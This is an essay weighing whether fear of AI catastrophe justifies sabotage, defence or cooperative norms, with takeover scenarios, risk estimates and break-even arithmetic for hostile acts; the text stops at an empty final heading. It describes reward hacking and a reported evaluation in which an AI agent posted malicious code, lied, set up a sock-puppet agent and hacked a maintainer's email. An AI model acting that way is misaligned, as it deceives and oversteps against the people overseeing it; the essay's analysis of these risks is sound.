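# Whether existential risk from AI justifies adversarial stances, defensive measures or cooperative norms

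## Background: the feared catastrophe, the actors and the three stances

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Many people who build, study or govern AI take this risk seriously, and some think the catastrophe could come within a few years. They disagree about which actions the risk justifies. A government that expects a rival to build an uncontrollable AI system might race to build its own first, sabotage the rival's, try to protect itself, or try to negotiate a halt. Companies and campaigners face similar choices on a smaller scale.

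### What people fear

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, separates four outcomes that are often given the same name. Extinction leaves no humans. Near-extinction means a drastically smaller population for thousands of years. In a loss of autonomy, AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. In a loss of control, AI systems hold political power but may leave people much freedom in private life. The paper does not count loss of control alone as existential, but the wider definition does if the loss is permanent.

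Loss of control usually means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The loss can be temporary, as when a company cannot shut down a misbehaving program for an afternoon. The researcher Paul Christiano is worried about permanent loss. He helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. On 9 November he opened the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano described an "AI takeover" as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and control what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would have as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would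 die, and said that even if they did not, a takeover would end human self-determination.

Most accounts of such a takeover involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. But superintelligence may not be necessary. Cappelen and colleagues point out that millions of human-level AIs, running much of the economy and many weapons systems, could also end up in a conflict with people and win.

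### How control could slip away

In September, Christiano (2026) explained the mechanism in two parts, one about speed and one about aims, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. The part about speed starts from the prospect of AI that can do all the work of AI researchers. Every improvement to such systems would yield more and better researchers, who would then find the next improvement. If this loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, six months of it could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made in nearly a decade. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. OpenAI has predicted that its systems might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months. Christiano's guess is several months to several years.

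An AI agent's aims could go wrong in training. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things, a grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Because the score is only a stand-in for what the developer wanted, an agent that fools the grader gets the same reward as one that does the job. Christiano fears that very capable agents trained this way will undermine human control, gather resources and hide their tracks. Hinton made the general point in Toronto that being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are two very different things (quoted in Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

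Christiano's example came from a 2026 safety evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent lied about what it had done, set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request, and hacked the maintainer's email. The case is good evidence that present agents will sometimes deceive people to finish a task. It provides little evidence about the speed of future progress, which is the other half of the argument.

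Either half could turn out wrong, and Cappelen and colleagues list four ways in which humanity might come through. Research could hit a scientific wall. Humanity could ban the dangerous research. Powerful AI could have goals that leave people alone, or people could reliably detect and disable the AI that does not. Catastrophe requires every one of these safeguards to fail, so its probability is a product:

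P(catastrophe) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

Each f is the chance that one safeguard fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If every f is one half, the result is about 6%. To get below 1%, a person equally confident in all four safeguards must think each has about a 68% chance of holding, even after the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that an optimist must be unreasonably confident to rule out significant risk. But they are considering a period of a few thousand years. Over three years, a scientific barrier or just slow progress is much more likely to prevent catastrophe, so a person can consistently think the long-run risk is large and the near-term risk is small.

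### How near and how large

Christiano's public estimates of the risk of AI takeover rose during the autumn of 2026. On 9 September he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and warned that these were subjective beliefs, not results from a precise model. In Toronto he called a takeover within three years a high risk, "something like a coin flip" if development went on as fast as possible. A week later he said in a podcast interview that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano put the odds of superintelligence arriving in the next twelve months at perhaps one in three if companies did not slow down, and pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. The coin flip is not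 directly comparable with the earlier 15%, because it assumes that nobody slows development.

Hinton's best-known estimate is for a different event, human extinction. In September he told the BBC that a 10% risk of it seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Other researchers disagree mainly about speed. In a November conversation summarised in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil gave it about 20%.

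METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, took a calmer view of existing models. In August, Anthropic had rated the risk from misalignment (its models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. Writing for METR on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, mostly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. METR had far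 more access to company data for its November report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

None of this contradicts Christiano, whose forecast concerns future models. A low risk rating based on limited capability will not carry over to a more capable successor. But low ratings do matter for anyone who wants to justify drastic action now by the danger of current systems. The evidence is also thin on every side. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, called the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent", to put it generously, and noted that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to seize control.

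Some scientists doubt the premise. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues called extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely". They argued that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting or altering the environment, and that AI is doing none of these. They added that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and cables. A fully automated economy would take a long time to build because robotics lags behind software, and people could intervene at every step towards it. This is a decent argument against sudden extinction but a weaker one against a takeover in Christiano's sense, since rulers can depend on their subjects for food and still rule them, and chances to intervene help only if people are willing to use them.

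Richards and colleagues also asked why AI researchers would not bomb data centres pre-emptively if they really believed in the risk. They took most researchers' opposition to such bombing as a sign that those researchers think the danger is remote. This inference holds only if believing in the danger would justify the bombing, and many believers deny that it would.

### The actors

Among states, the United States and China matter most. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to be the first to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite this and President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as signs that Americans believe a race is on. The three do not think China is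 yet set on racing to superintelligence. Governments also worry about the technology itself. On 30 September 2026, METR's president testified about incidents with AI agents at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on "Rogue AI" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable systems. They compete with one another while their leaders warn about the systems they are building. Cotra noted that by late September both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes the risk seriously, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* he complained that some others who do "called for extreme actions" in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify them.

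Campaigners range from research institutes to street protesters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California is among the most pessimistic. In *The Problem*, written for MIRI, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction", and that only a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can prevent it.

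### Fear of a rival and fear of the technology

Governments have reason to fear a rival's success even if the rival's AI stays under perfect control. The first state to reach superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Rendall and colleagues list ways this might happen. Superintelligence might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defence, and either would leave the enemy's nuclear weapons unable to deter an attack. It might also help to invent new biological weapons. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the available countermeasures, and other analysts expect espionage to erode any lead. Rendall and colleagues answer that the worry could make states quick to use force in a crisis even if it is unfounded.

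The fear that a rival will win differs from the fear that nobody will stay in control, although both often appear in the same speech. Knowing that the rival's AI would do exactly what the rival told it would reassure someone who fears the technology, but not someone who fears the rival. If one's own side got there first with a system that nobody could steer, someone who had feared only the rival would have the outcome they wanted, but would still be at risk of being killed by the system.

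Fear of a rival is a reason to go faster, keep secrets and hold the other side back, whereas fear of the technology is a reason to slow everyone down, oneself included. It is even a reason to give safety methods to a competitor, because a competitor's accident could be fatal to both. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing serves the first fear at the expense of the second, since it pushes states and companies to cut corners on safety. Racing also raises the risk of war. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about dates but agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will need a global treaty.

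Both fears are reasons to guard against theft, so a person who mainly fears the technology still has to think about rivals. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them, which he thinks would take at least some months and possibly six to twelve. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarised the argument that China could otherwise steal the superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and that the companies could then no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

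### Three stances

An actor takes an adversarial stance when it seeks safety by defeating, coercing or disabling another actor. It takes a defensive stance when it seeks safety by making itself harder to harm, without disabling anyone else. It takes a cooperative stance when it relies on cooperative norms, which are rules such as honesty, promise-keeping, lawfulness or reciprocity that it keeps even when breaking them looks useful.

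An actor can combine these stances. A laboratory can guard its servers and also deal honestly with its competitors, and a company that sues a rival to shut down a product acts against that rival while obeying the law. To classify a single act, it helps to ask what has to happen for the act to make anyone safer.

A cyberattack on a rival's training run, the long computation that produces a new model, is adversarial whatever the attacker's motive, because it works only by damaging the rival's project. A hotline for reporting AI incidents is cooperative, and it works only if each side reports truthfully even when the truth is embarrassing. A lawful protest outside a laboratory works by persuasion and stays within cooperative norms, but protesters who block the doors or threaten the staff are using coercion. A ban on exporting advanced AI chips is harder to classify and falls between adversarial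 and defensive. It looks adversarial because it makes the seller safer only if the buyer ends up with less computing power. Yet nothing the buyer already owns stops working, and a government can fairly say that declining to sell its own country's goods does not disable anyone else's systems.

Actor and target may also describe the same act quite differently:

| Act | How the actor may describe it | How the target may see it |
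|---|---|---|
| Chip export ban | Keeping a dangerous tool from a possible enemy | An attempt to hold a whole country back |
| Protest outside a laboratory | A public appeal to conscience | Intimidation of staff |
| Cyberattack on a training run | Self-defence against a machine that could kill everyone | Aggression, perhaps the start of a war |
| Shared incident hotline | Honest warning that protects both sides | A channel for spying or false alarms |

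The mismatch can arise without bad faith. A government might restrict chips because it wants AI to develop more slowly everywhere, or because it wants to dominate. The two policies look much the same from abroad, so a cautious target will prepare for the worse one. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which steps one side takes to protect itself make the other side less safe and prompt a response. Sorting acts by how they work rather than by their stated purpose gives both sides something they can check, though it does not remove the dilemma.

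## The argument from urgency, premise by premise

The argument from urgency turns the fear of an AI catastrophe into a case for hostile action. It has four premises:

1. Catastrophe is likely and near.
2. Ordinary cooperation will be too slow to prevent it.
3. A hostile act, such as sabotaging a rival's laboratory, would lower the risk.
4. The act would do less harm than it averts.

Anyone who accepts all four can conclude that the act is justified, even if a law or a promise would normally forbid it.

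People on opposite sides of the AI debate accept parts of the argument. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, by the physicist Max Tegmark (2025), describes a camp that thinks superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and therefore wants its own company or country to build it first. Like people who would sabotage a rival's AI project, this camp expects cooperation to fail, but it hopes to build superintelligence before the rival does.

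### Is catastrophe likely and near?

The strongest case for alarm comes from people who have worked on AI systems. On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, recounted both statements but disagreed with them, and worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

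The computer scientist Cal Newport raised a more basic objection in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI" and that nobody has any idea how to do it. If he is right, the argument from urgency fails at its first step. But not knowing how to build something today is weak evidence that it won't be built within several years, especially if the companies manage to hand their research over to AI. The dispute is still open, and Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios That Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026) noted that it had heated up since several executives endorsed slowing down.

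Hubinger's figure of "more than 10% within a decade" is alarming, but a probability above 10% is not obviously "likely", and an event most of a decade away may not be "near". Someone who accepts the figure could still believe there is time to negotiate.

### Is cooperation too slow?

In *Existential risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom argued that ordinary risk management is ineffective against existential risks, partly because nobody can learn from the accident. Engineers usually get a design right by letting early versions fail, but the first failure of a superhuman machine could leave no chance to try again. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom later compared invention to pulling balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity is exposed to such a ball as long as governments cannot police small groups or stop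 one another from defecting. He considered this a pro tanto reason, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh, for stronger surveillance and a global authority capable of decisive action.

History gives the other side some support. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI and about as pessimistic on AI as anyone, pointed out in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on many parts of the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while hating each other. A commenter on Tegmark's essay cited the 1975 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which scientists kept without any law. Neither precedent fits very well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima, and the DNA moratorium did not have to restrain an industry whose main chip supplier is worth trillions of dollars.

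The first two premises are also in tension. Washington and Moscow cooperated because neither expected to do well out of a nuclear war. If everyone thinks an AI catastrophe is likely and near, everyone has a strong reason to cooperate quickly. Franzen also reported that within days of Hubinger's estimate, Anthropic's chief executive was calling for cooperation between laboratories and between countries. The belief that cooperation will fail is most plausible when only one side is frightened, or when the others become frightened too late.

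### Would a hostile act lower the risk?

A hostile act, such as wrecking the leading company's training run, might delay that company by a few months. The delay could be valuable if people used it well, for example to guard algorithms against theft, as Christiano wants. Some people hope for much more from a pivotal act, one large action by a small group that stops all other dangerous AI projects.

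Yudkowsky thinks unlawful violence would achieve almost nothing. A superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the world from its data centre, so a ban has to hold everywhere. If one AI company collapsed, others would buy its chips. If one researcher stopped work, somebody else would make the same discovery a few months later. Shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. Yudkowsky compares the would-be attacker to a parent who kills puppies because a child has cancer, which would not cure the child however certain the diagnosis.

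One commenter objected that the comparison misses how attackers reason. They pick a target that does contribute to the danger, so they are more like someone who kills smokers to stop cancer. The objection is fair. Yudkowsky concedes that an attack might cause a short delay, and someone who thinks a short delay could save the world will not be persuaded by the puppy comparison. But that person still has to explain who would use the extra months, and for what.

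The point about replacement is a very strong argument against violence by individuals but a weaker one against strikes by a great power, which could hit many sites at once. Yudkowsky wants a treaty whose members would destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed. A state that acts alone also has to worry about how the target will respond. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might avoid a preventive war, which a rival might start if it expected American AI to leave it defenceless later. Analysts disagree widely about how likely this is, but the paper suggests that making rivals a little more confident that nobody will dominate them could be enough to prevent it. A cyberattack on a rival's laboratory would reduce that confidence.

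### The break-even condition

These considerations fit into a short calculation. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if nobody acts. The act succeeds with probability q and then cuts the risk by a. Otherwise it raises the risk by b, because the target retaliates, hides its work or speeds up. The expected risk after the act is

p − qa + (1 − q)b

This is lower than p only when

q > b / (a + b)

Suppose success would cut the risk by 20 percentage points and failure would raise it by 10, so a = 0.20 and b = 0.10. Then q must exceed 0.10/0.30, or one third. The starting risk p has dropped out of the condition:

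| Starting risk | After success | After failure | Expected risk if q = 1/4 | If q = 1/3 | If q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 40% | 32.5% | 30% | 25% |
| 60% | 40% | 70% | 62.5% | 60% | 55% |

Two people who agree about a and b should therefore agree about whether the act lowers the risk, even if one is twice as alarmed as the other. To choose a stance, an actor also needs evidence about how likely the act is to succeed and how much harm it would do if it failed, and a forecast of catastrophe doesn't provide that evidence.

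The condition is also too lenient because it compares the act with doing nothing. Suppose a peaceful option, such as a negotiated halt, would cut the risk by c on average, and the hostile act would ruin it. Then q must exceed (b + c)/(a + b). With c = 0.05, the required chance of success rises from one third to one half.

The level of risk does matter in that it limits both a and b. An act can't remove more risk than there is, so if the starting risk is 5%, a is at most 0.05, and with b still at 0.10 the act needs more than a two-thirds chance of success. Someone who puts the risk at 95% thinks a failed act can add at most five percentage points, so with a = 0.20 a one-in-five chance of success is enough to break even. This nothing-to-lose reasoning is valid for someone who is nearly certain of doom, but Hubinger's and Christiano's published estimates are far lower than that.

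A defender of urgency could also say that a and b depend on p. Perhaps success would halve the risk, while failure would halve the chance of safety. Then q must exceed 1 − p, which is 70% at a starting risk of 30% but only 40% at a starting risk of 60%. On this assumption, a higher starting risk does lower the chance of success needed to justify a hostile act. The defender would have to show that hostile acts change the risk in this way, and even at a starting risk of 60% would still need some independent reason to expect a chance of success above 40%.

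### Is the harm smaller than the harm averted?

An act that lowers the risk of catastrophe can still do other harm, such as killing bystanders or starting a war that doesn't cause extinction. Defenders of the act can reply that, with more than eight billion people in the world, cutting the risk of extinction by five percentage points saves about 400 million lives on average, and that few acts of sabotage would kill anywhere near that many.

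The argument also depends on the level of risk. If the starting risk is 1%, even an act that removed it completely would save only about 80 million lives on average, and a war between nuclear powers could kill that many. A high level of risk also reduces the weight of lasting harms, such as a broken treaty, because they affect only people who survive. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that everyone will die anyway will discount such harms by more than half. This discount is coherent, but an actor who overestimates the danger will also give too little weight to almost everything the act destroys.

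The main objection to this arithmetic is that the harm is certain while the benefit is a guess. The people harmed also have not agreed to the trade. One commenter on Tegmark's essay called it "grossly immoral" to put other people in grave danger needlessly and without asking them, on the basis of a "naive utilitarian calculus". The commenter was criticizing people in the AI safety community, but the objection applies equally to a saboteur who risks a war for everyone's good.

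### How short timelines change the choice

If catastrophe is only a year or two away, there is little time to negotiate a treaty, which favours hostile action. But there is also little time to repair broken trust or correct a mistake, which counts against it. A government that wrongly attacks a laboratory can apologise, pay compensation and eventually negotiate again if it has decades to do so, but if the dangerous period begins next spring, the government will enter it with an enemy.

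Some invented numbers show how the two effects can offset each other. Suppose that a, the cut in risk from a successful act, is 0.20 in both cases. With ten years to go, a failed act might raise the risk by only 0.05, because the damage can be repaired, while the peaceful option it spoils would have cut the risk by 0.10. The act then needs a 60% chance of success. With one year to go, the peaceful option might cut the risk by only 0.02, but a failed act might raise it by 0.20. The act then needs a 55% chance. The shorter timeline barely changes the required chance, and slightly different numbers would move it in either direction.

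An actor also has to plan for being wrong about the date. Christiano's figure of roughly a 10% chance of takeover in the coming year leaves about a 90% chance that none occurs. Anyone who breaks an agreement because of that year's danger will most likely still face the same technology afterwards, with fewer partners.

Campaigners have had a milder version of this dispute. Some readers objected that Tegmark was dividing the safety community into hostile camps. One person answered that they too disliked polarisation, but "I also don't like all of my loved ones being killed", and that people sometimes have to fight very hard for what they want. Others replied that stirring up resentment works at first but does serious harm later. One of them added that advocates of caution have the better arguments but are a minority, so they would do well in a discussion and badly in a fight. If so, the danger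 being near would not improve their chances of winning.

Bostrom advised using times of relative peace to build better ways of resolving international disputes. Someone who expects a short timeline has good reason to start at once, since a hotline or a working relationship between officials is hard to improvise during a crisis.

### Supreme emergency

Many people reject the idea that anyone may harm the innocent whenever the benefits outweigh the harms, yet they hesitate to keep every rule while their whole society perishes. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer tried to define when such rules may be broken, borrowing Winston Churchill's phrase "supreme emergency" for a danger that is both imminent and horrible beyond the ordinary horrors of war. In a supreme emergency, he argues, leaders with no other means left may override even the rule against deliberately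 killing civilians, but they still do wrong and have to bear the guilt.

Walzer's example is the British bombing of German cities. After the fall of France in 1940, a Nazi victory looked close, and Britain had no other weapon that could hurt Germany. Its bombers could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Walzer thinks the decision to bomb cities was defensible at that point. By mid-1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and Britain had other ways to win, so in his view the bombing was no longer justified. The raids went on until 1945, and most of the civilians they killed died after the emergency was over. The philosopher Igor Primoratz thinks even the early bombing was unjustified and calls the campaign an "utterly indefensible" atrocity.

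Walzer was harsher about an earlier British plan. In April 1940, before the danger was extreme, Britain mined the waters of neutral Norway to cut off Germany's supply of iron ore. Germany invaded Norway the next day and kept its supply. Churchill had been talking of supreme emergency for months, but Walzer thought the plan was mere expediency.

The doctrine fits AI badly. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* lists Walzer's conditions: a state must be the victim of aggression, it must be about to lose militarily, and defeat must mean catastrophe. A permanent loss of control would be catastrophic enough, but a company that trains a dangerous system by mistake is reckless without being an aggressor. Perhaps the aggression condition should be dropped, since it would be odd to allow desperate measures against an army but forbid them against an equally deadly plague. Without an aggressor, though, the measures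 may harm people who belong to no hostile side, such as patients in a hospital that shares a power grid with the targeted laboratory.

Walzer's separate test for striking an enemy first gives a similar result. He requires a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. An AI company is certainly making active preparations, and waiting may well be dangerous, but its staff do not intend to injure anybody. A rival state that openly sought to dominate others would come closer to meeting the test.

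Imminence is the hardest condition to meet when the evidence is in dispute. In 1940 anyone could see that the German army had reached the English Channel. In 2026 METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, while Christiano thought there might be a 50% chance of a takeover within three years. Informed people can also be wrong about an emergency. Physicists who feared a Nazi atomic bomb urged the United States to build one first, then learned in late 1944 that the Germans had made little progress. The United States continued its programme anyway and dropped the bombs on Japan.

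In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron asks whether a society's enemies could use the exemption too. With AI, they plainly could. If fear of superintelligence permits the United States to sabotage a laboratory in China, it also permits China to sabotage one in California. An exemption that each side can claim based on its own forecasts is a poor way to keep either safe.

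Supporters of force under a treaty accept much tighter limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would permit narrowly targeted airstrikes only after all diplomacy had failed and require them to stop once the threat was gone. An actor who only predicts that diplomacy would fail has not met the first condition.

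### Rules that hold up to a threshold

Deontology is the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would produce better results. Its critics ask what happens when keeping a rule brings disaster. One answer, associated with Immanuel Kant, is to do justice even if the world perishes, which existential risk from AI makes a literal possibility. The more popular answer is threshold deontology, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* defines as the view that moral rules apply until the consequences become dire enough, after which the right act depends on consequences. For example, a person may not torture an innocent to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand, if the threshold lies in between. A sliding-scale version sets a higher threshold for worse wrongs, so it would take less to justify lying to a rival than killing its engineers.

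Critics say that nobody can explain why the threshold should be a thousand lives and not nine hundred. An exact threshold also leads to strange results. If the group in danger is one life short of it, someone might be allowed to pull another person into danger so that killing an innocent to save the whole group becomes permissible.

Extinction passes any threshold anyone would propose, so the exact threshold matters less for AI than how we treat uncertainty. Suppose the threshold is a thousand lives and people multiply the number of lives saved by the probability of saving them. Then a one-in-eight-million chance of saving all eight billion people meets it. Almost any act with some imaginable connection to human survival would qualify, and the rules would no longer restrain anyone who invoked extinction. A threshold deontologist can avoid this by requiring good evidence that disaster is coming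 and that the act would probably stop it. That requirement is sensible, but it excludes most hostile acts based on forecasts as disputed as the present ones.

Under threshold deontology, a defender of urgency must show that the threshold has been crossed and also meet the break-even condition. That condition still applies past the threshold because consequences then decide whether the act is justified, and they must be good on balance.

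### Stakes large enough to justify anything

For those who count future generations, the stakes far exceed eight billion lives. Vivek Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, objects that this makes a billion deaths look insignificant beside 10⁵⁸ possible future lives. On those figures, cutting the risk by one part in 10⁴⁹ would offset a billion deaths. Haldar calls this reasoning "guilt-laundering".

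Enormous stakes can also be used to argue for building AI despite the danger. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Dan Hendrycks (2026) warns that some utilitarians at AI companies, who want the greatest total well-being, imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. The same method can therefore justify both destroying an AI laboratory and risking humanity on that laboratory's success. It gives little guidance because its answer depends on tiny probabilities that nobody can measure.

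Some critics go further and argue that the belief in AI risk should itself be rejected because it could be misused. Yudkowsky replies that this is the fallacy of appeal to consequences. Whether superintelligence could kill everyone depends on facts about machines, which do not change because someone might use them to argue for violence. The people who feared in 1945 that the spread of nuclear weapons would end in nuclear war built a coalition for non-proliferation rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity.

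Yudkowsky is right about the belief, but Haldar's objection still applies to the step from huge stakes to permission. A person can resist that step by asking for evidence that a particular act would work, and by refusing to let minute probabilities outweigh known victims. The misuse of a belief also bears on how people should express it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* that a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, and that some people online blamed "AI doomers". Tech Policy Press' *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti-tech violence* argued for toning down the language. Yudkowsky answered that leaders should tell their followers not to be violent, and that society should not let the possible acts of a madman decide what people may say about a danger to everyone. A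 speaker can give an honest estimate of the risk and also explain why an attack would not reduce it.

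## Cooperative norms and acting alone in an emergency

Under the break-even condition, an actor judges each hostile act on its own evidence. An actor who keeps a cooperative norm has decided part of the question in advance. If a laboratory tells its competitors about accidents only when doing so does it no harm, they can conclude nothing from a month without reports, because the laboratory would also keep quiet about a serious accident. A laboratory with a norm of honesty reports accidents even when doing so will lose it customers, so its competitors can believe it when it reports none.

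A norm has to hold when breaking it looks useful. Breaking it can look very useful if everyone's life seems to be at stake, so anyone who defends the norm has to explain why an actor should keep it even then.

### Being someone others can rely on

The puzzle is hardest for consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results. If breaking a promise would do more good than keeping it, they seem bound to break it. In *Integrity for consequentialists*, Christiano (2016) proposed a solution that makes only one change to the usual weighing of results. When he considers an act, he pretends that choosing it would let everyone know he is the sort of person who chooses such acts.

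Suppose two AI companies promise each other to pause training while they improve their security, and one later sees a chance to resume in secret and gain a six-month lead. In an ordinary calculation, the company weighs the lead against the risk of getting caught. Christiano would also consider what would have happened if the other company had known from the start that this one would cheat under these conditions. The other company would never have paused, so the tempted company has to weigh its lead against the loss of the whole pause, including the part it has already enjoyed.

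Christiano acknowledges that a decision cannot change the past. But people form expectations about someone from past conduct, the conduct of similar people, reputation, reasoning about what the person would do, and reading character. Most of these depend on what the person is really like, so on average others will partly detect a willingness to cheat. Some of the argument also depends on a contested theory of rational choice, which allows people to consider that others who resemble them will probably decide as they do. Christiano accepts that theory and admits that readers who reject it will find some of his considerations irrelevant.

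He also argues that secrecy helps a cheat less than one might expect. If a penalty of 10 units is enough to deter a breach with a 50% chance of detection, a breach with a 5% chance needs a penalty of 100, because the expected penalty is then 5 units in both cases. Observers also see only a tenth as many breaches of the second kind, so each one they catch is much stronger evidence about the cheat's character. Outsiders can see very little of what happens inside an AI company's training runs, so a company caught cheating there should expect others to assume the worst about everything else they can't see.

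Christiano's rule is not absolute. He says he would probably lie if even refusing to answer a question would reveal something he needed to hide, and he treats a promise as a strong reason to act rather than an unbreakable constraint. But he thinks someone bound only by the literal content of their word is barely more useful as an ally than someone with no scruples. His test excludes exceptions that work only if nobody expects them. For example, it excludes a government breaking its agreements when its own forecasters become frightened, because the government couldn't usefully announce that policy in advance. A group of states could still use force against a project their treaty bans, because they can announce this in advance and lose nothing when others believe them.

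An exception for emergencies can also get the party that claims it attacked. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival will sabotage its main laboratory, and counts that loss as 100. Waiting has an expected loss of 30, so striking first looks better if it would mean a loss of 20. If the chance of sabotage were 10%, the expected loss from waiting would be only 10, and waiting would look better. If the rival's promises are known to lapse in emergencies, the government's estimate could easily rise from 10% to 30%, and the government would then have to guess when the rival will next see an emergency.

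Some people doubt that calculated integrity is enough. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* (2022) argues that people more easily trust someone who abhors lying than someone who merely wants to avoid a liar's reputation. On this view, a real aversion to certain acts is safer than a good argument against them, because an argument can change overnight. Christiano moved partly in this direction. Six years after the essay, he still broadly endorsed it but had become more sympathetic to moral norms that don't rest on consequences, and thought some of his earlier attempts to derive them from consequences had involved motivated reasoning.

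### Judgement that leans toward power

An actor that breaks a norm for everyone's good relies on its own estimate of what would be good for everyone. Yudkowsky (2008) gave a reason to distrust such estimates in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He suggested that evolution shaped people to overthrow a corrupt ruler in the sincere belief that they are morally better, and then to behave much as the old ruler did. If so, a person's feeling that their own seizure of power would benefit the whole tribe is poor evidence that it would.

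Yudkowsky therefore wanted a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so *would* help. If the rule covered only cases where seizing power *seems* to help, people would reply that in their own case it really would.

Philosophers often test such rules with a case in which killing one innocent person is certain to save five. Yudkowsky first answers that humans can never be that certain, because their judgement about such things is so unreliable. He then calls this answer a dodge, since people sometimes do face such choices and every legal system accepts some risk of jailing the innocent. His rule corrects for a known bias, and he says he would not impose it on AIs that made well-calibrated estimates.

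The evolutionary story is plausible, but Yudkowsky gives little evidence for it beyond a general appeal to history. The bias, though, doesn't depend on that story. People who would run the only remaining AI project have an obvious interest in concluding that the world needs only one. The researcher Richard Ngo has raised a related worry about power-seeking among AI safety groups. Even a moderate bias can reverse a decision. In the earlier example, a hostile act needed more than a one-in-three chance of success to lower the risk. A group that gives its own plan a 50% chance would go ahead. If such groups are typically twice as confident as they should be, the real chance is 25% and the plan would raise the risk.

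### Cheats and short deadlines

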